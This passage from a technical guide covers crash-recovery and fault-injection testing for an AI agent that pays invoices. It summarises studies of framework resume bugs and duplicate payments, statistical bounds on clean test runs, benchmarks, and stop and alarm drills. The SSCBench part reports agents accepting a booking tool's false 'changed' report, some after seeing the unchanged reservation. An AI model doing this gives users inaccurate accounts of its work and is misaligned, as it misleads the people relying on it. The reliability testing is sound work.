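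*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) reports a very similar test on a small agent runtime. Xu recorded 96 model answers once and replayed them in 7,513 trials on Windows and again on Linux, with crashes, lost replies, stops and other faults. Xu counted the effects using a record at the receiving service, separate from the runtime's own. The results were the same on both systems.

| Version of the runtime | Repeated effects | Recovery |
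|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0 of 200 crash and replay trials | 300 of 300 |
| Three simpler versions | 117 of 200 for each | No recovery routine |
| Full version without its own record of actions | 0 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
| Full version without a check at the service after a crash | 0 of 200 | Outcome still unclear after 100 of 100 crashes that followed an effect |

The last two versions would pass a test that only counted duplicates. The test for the invoice job must also check that the harness recognises a completed payment and finishes the run.

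After a lost reply, Xu's simpler versions repeated every ordinary action, but they never repeated an action that the service accepted only from a particular earlier state. An accounting system gives the same protection if it pays an invoice only while that invoice is marked unpaid.

Xu had no proof that the lost-reply faults in the first round had happened as planned, so Xu marked those 500 trials on each system as unknown and ran a new set that logged each fault. The invoice test should log its kills too, because a run that was never interrupted looks like a perfect recovery. Xu tested a single runtime, with each trial on one machine, against a service that Xu also built, so the results show what each safeguard does in principle but don't predict failure rates elsewhere.

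### What 660 clean runs prove

Suppose all 660 runs pass. If the job fails with probability *p* at one interruption point, the chance that 20 independent runs there all pass is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 14%. After 20 clean runs, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate at that point is below about 14%. For *n* clean runs, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

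| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 660 | 0.45% |

The last row applies to the whole test only as an average over the 33 points. If the job failed 10% of the time at one point and never at the others, the average would be 0.3%, well within the limit. There would be a 12% chance that all 20 runs at the bad point passed, in which case the team would miss the fault.

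Real crashes also don't hit the 33 points equally often. If a payment takes a tenth of a second to prepare, three seconds to get a reply and a tenth of a second to save, about 94% of crashes during a payment will come while the harness is waiting for the reply, so extra repeats are most useful there. The team can also pool the ten payments if the same code handles them all, which gives 200 runs for that stage and a limit of 1.5%. But pooling would hide a fault that affects only the last payment, such as one in the step that leads to the email.

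Proving a failure rate below 1% at each point separately would take 9,867 runs. That is probably unnecessary for this job, because these rates apply only after an interruption. If the harness crashes on one night in 100 and recovers wrongly 14% of the time, the team can expect about one wrong recovery every two years.

All these limits assume independent runs. Twenty repeats with the same invoices and recorded answers may all follow the same path, in which case they provide little more evidence than one run. In one comparison Xu gives between the full runtime and a simple one, the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference is about 10⁻¹⁹ if every trial is treated as independent, but about 0.008 if each of the 12 underlying cases is counted once. The invoice test should therefore use a different set of invoices for each repeat and have a live model write the answers.

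At six minutes each, 660 runs take 66 hours, or less than seven if ten run at once. At the earlier example price, the model's input would cost up to about $2,750. A version of the test that uses recorded answers instead of the live model costs almost nothing. It can run once per point after every code change, with the live model used only for the full test.

### How five frameworks resume

A harness built on an existing framework resumes interrupted runs the way that framework does. Khan's *Resume Means Resume* sets out six properties that a framework should have when it resumes a run.

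| Property | What it means for the invoice job |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from its last saved state |
| Effect exactly-once | No payment repeats, however often the run stops and resumes |
| Fork determinism | If the manager deliberately goes back and changes her "yes" to "no", the new branch of the run follows the "no" |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save invalid data |
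| Consume-once | An approval takes effect once, even if it arrives twice |
| Recovery determinism | Two restarts from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |

Khan adds two requirements. Callers must be able to mark a second answer as either a repeat or a deliberate change, because otherwise no framework can always satisfy both fork determinism and consume-once. A run must also eventually finish, because a framework that refused every resume would still satisfy all six properties.

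Khan wrote a reference design in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a program to check every state the design could reach. None of the 7.4 million states in the larger version violated the properties being checked. When Khan added faults modelled on real frameworks, the program found violations within four to six steps in the smaller version. A separate machine-checked proof extends the result for the fault-free design to any size. These results apply only to the design, which a real framework may not follow.

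Khan tested five frameworks, in the versions current in July 2026, by running scripted tasks without a model and keeping a separate record of their effects.

| Framework | Properties it broke | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Effect exactly-once after a crash, fork determinism, checkpoint validity, and consume-once when several processes answer together | It didn't repeat completed work after an ordinary pause for approval |
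| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Prefix continuation and effect exactly-once | Khan didn't test the other four |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | None of the five tested, when restoring a snapshot | One way of waiting for a person repeats earlier work, as its documentation warns |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | None of the four tested | It couldn't resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | None of the three tested | It leaves the caller to store the saved state |

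The CrewAI result shows why the ledger has to be separate from the task's own data. A task completed its first step and crashed in its second. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes without rerunning completed work, but the restored task ran the first step again. CrewAI had also rebuilt the task's data from the start, so the final count was correct and only the ledger showed that the first step had taken effect twice. If that step had charged a card, the customer would have paid twice while the task's data looked correct.

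Khan killed a two-step LangGraph task after each of its five save operations. In the four cases where the task was not yet complete, resuming it repeated finished work.

LangGraph can run an approved action more than once when several processes deliver an answer to the same approval request. With 16 processes, one approval triggered the action 16 times in each of the ten repetitions, on both databases tested. In tests with a longer approved step, nearly every process that answered while the step was running also ran it. If a manager's approval of the $7,200 bill reached two copies of the harness, both could pay it. Khan's repair, which is off by default, makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before starting the step. In the tests, only one process ran the step with the repair on.

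These tests show that the faults exist in particular versions, but they don't measure how often users encounter them. Khan also tried an alternative, DBOS, an engine built for long-running workflows, and it passed every test it was given. DBOS took about three to five times as long as LangGraph to act on an approval, which would hardly matter for ten payments a night.

Khan also checked the tests by making eight small changes to the LangGraph code that handles resuming, and the tests detected all eight. The finance team can do something similar by removing the idempotency key from the harness. If all 660 runs still pass, the test isn't detecting duplicates.

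### Fault-injection tools for agents

Ready-made tools can also inject faults, but most of them don't test for double payments.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) simulates timeouts, dropped connections, rate limits and incomplete or outdated data in scheduling, travel, support and shopping tasks. Simple agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and agents that reflected on their failures before trying again recovered from 35 of 52. The tests used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are old models, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

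ReliabilityBench checks the final state of the simulated service, which is better than trusting the agent's answer. But its published procedure returns a timeout without running the tool, so retrying after a timeout is always safe, and an agent that immediately resends every timed-out payment would score well.

AgentCheck (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records the tool results from a normal run, then runs the agent again with one result changed. After a developer adds a fix, AgentCheck repeats exactly the same fault. Mazumder and Lia tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault, including 36 adapted from an earlier benchmark, ToolMisuseBench. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. Wrong, outdated or empty results caused the most trouble because they carry no error message. The best agent passed only 29 of the 40 scenarios with such results.

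In AgentCheck's timeout tests, adding retries raised the weakest agent's pass rate from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10. AgentCheck mainly tests how the agent behaves after a fault, such as whether it invents an answer, and doesn't count duplicate writes. A team that added retries to a payment tool to pass the timeout tests could therefore introduce double payments without noticing. AgentCheck also sends calls to the live tools once the agent departs from the recorded run, so an invoice agent must be connected to a test double.

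*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a fault that the 33 interruption points do not cover. An airline's booking tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101 runs they never saw the unchanged reservation, in 27 they saw it too late, and in 17 they saw it first and relied on the report anyway.

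The right remedy depends on whether the agent had the evidence in time. In 84 of the 101 runs it didn't, and a lookup by the harness would have supplied the evidence. In the other 17 it did, so only a check outside the model would have helped. The invoice test should include a "paid" reply for a payment that doesn't exist, and record what the agent had seen before it wrote its summary.

### Drills on the live system

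The team has to practise stopping and resuming the agent on the live system, with the real scheduler, login and alert service, to find problems that a test double can't reveal. For example, the manager may have a new phone number or may have forgotten the password for the stop page. To keep the drill safe, the agent can preview payments instead of sending them, or send one real payment of $1 to an account the company owns.

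In a stop drill, the manager presses "Stop" on her phone after the second payment. The team measures the time until the harness refuses new calls and checks the ledger for anything that began later. It then resumes the job and confirms that the remaining invoices go through. The drill should also test the button that shuts everything down.

In an alarm drill, somebody holds back the success ping after a normal run. The missed-run alarm should reach the manager at the planned time, and then her deputy if she doesn't respond. Staff should know the week of the drill, so that a clerk doesn't see the alert and pay ten invoices by hand.

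Drills reveal steps that fail when stopping or resuming an agent, but they are too rare to measure reliability. Four successful drills in a year are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%.

### When to test again

A passed test applies to the system as it was that day. The team should repeat the parts that a change could affect.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model or prompt | The runs with a live model |
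| Tools or the accounting system's API | The comparison of the test double with the real service, then all 33 points |
| Harness, framework or a library it uses | All 33 points and the stop tests |
| Staff, phone numbers, logins or alert service | The drills |

Results from He and colleagues varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the tool's report in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30. Small changes outside the model also affected the results. In a separate comparison, the agent relied on the false report in 76 of 115 runs when it had a cue to read the reservation back, and in all 115 when the cue was removed.

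Software updates can break recovery even when the job itself hasn't changed. Khan cites two LangGraph faults that users reported in the 1.1 versions and that no longer appeared in 1.2.9. With the same settings, CrewAI wrote checkpoints in an installation with pinned library versions but not in another installation. The team should pin the versions of everything the harness uses and test before updating. A vendor may change a hosted model without notice, so a small monthly test with the live model is worthwhile even if the team has changed nothing.

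### Faults that nobody thought to simulate

Tests simulate only the faults someone has listed, and the next real failure may not be one of them. The 33 points leave out payment requests that execute late or arrive twice, which caused the most duplicates among the frontier models in Li's benchmark. The team can add both to the test double, but other gaps are harder to close. Khan's crashes kill a process but don't imitate a power failure that leaves a file half written. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, so it wouldn't cover the accounting system going down and the token expiring on the same night.

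A test that looks only for expected kinds of damage can also miss harm. Some of the harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov found in recorded runs did not repeat any action, so the test should compare the accounting system's entire final state with the expected one. Even 660 runs may never trigger an endless loop that a search of the code could find.

Replaying recorded failures is a partial remedy. When a real run goes wrong, the harness can save the model's answers, every request and reply, and their timing. The team replays the run against the test double, confirms that the failure recurs, fixes the harness and keeps the recording as a permanent test. Khan built the LangGraph tests similarly, from faults that users had reported publicly.

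A replay stops matching the original run once the repaired harness makes a different call. The recording has no reply to that call, so the test double has to supply one, which may be wrong. The collection also contains only failures that somebody noticed. If an invoice run overpays a supplier and nobody compares the amounts, that run won't be made into a test.
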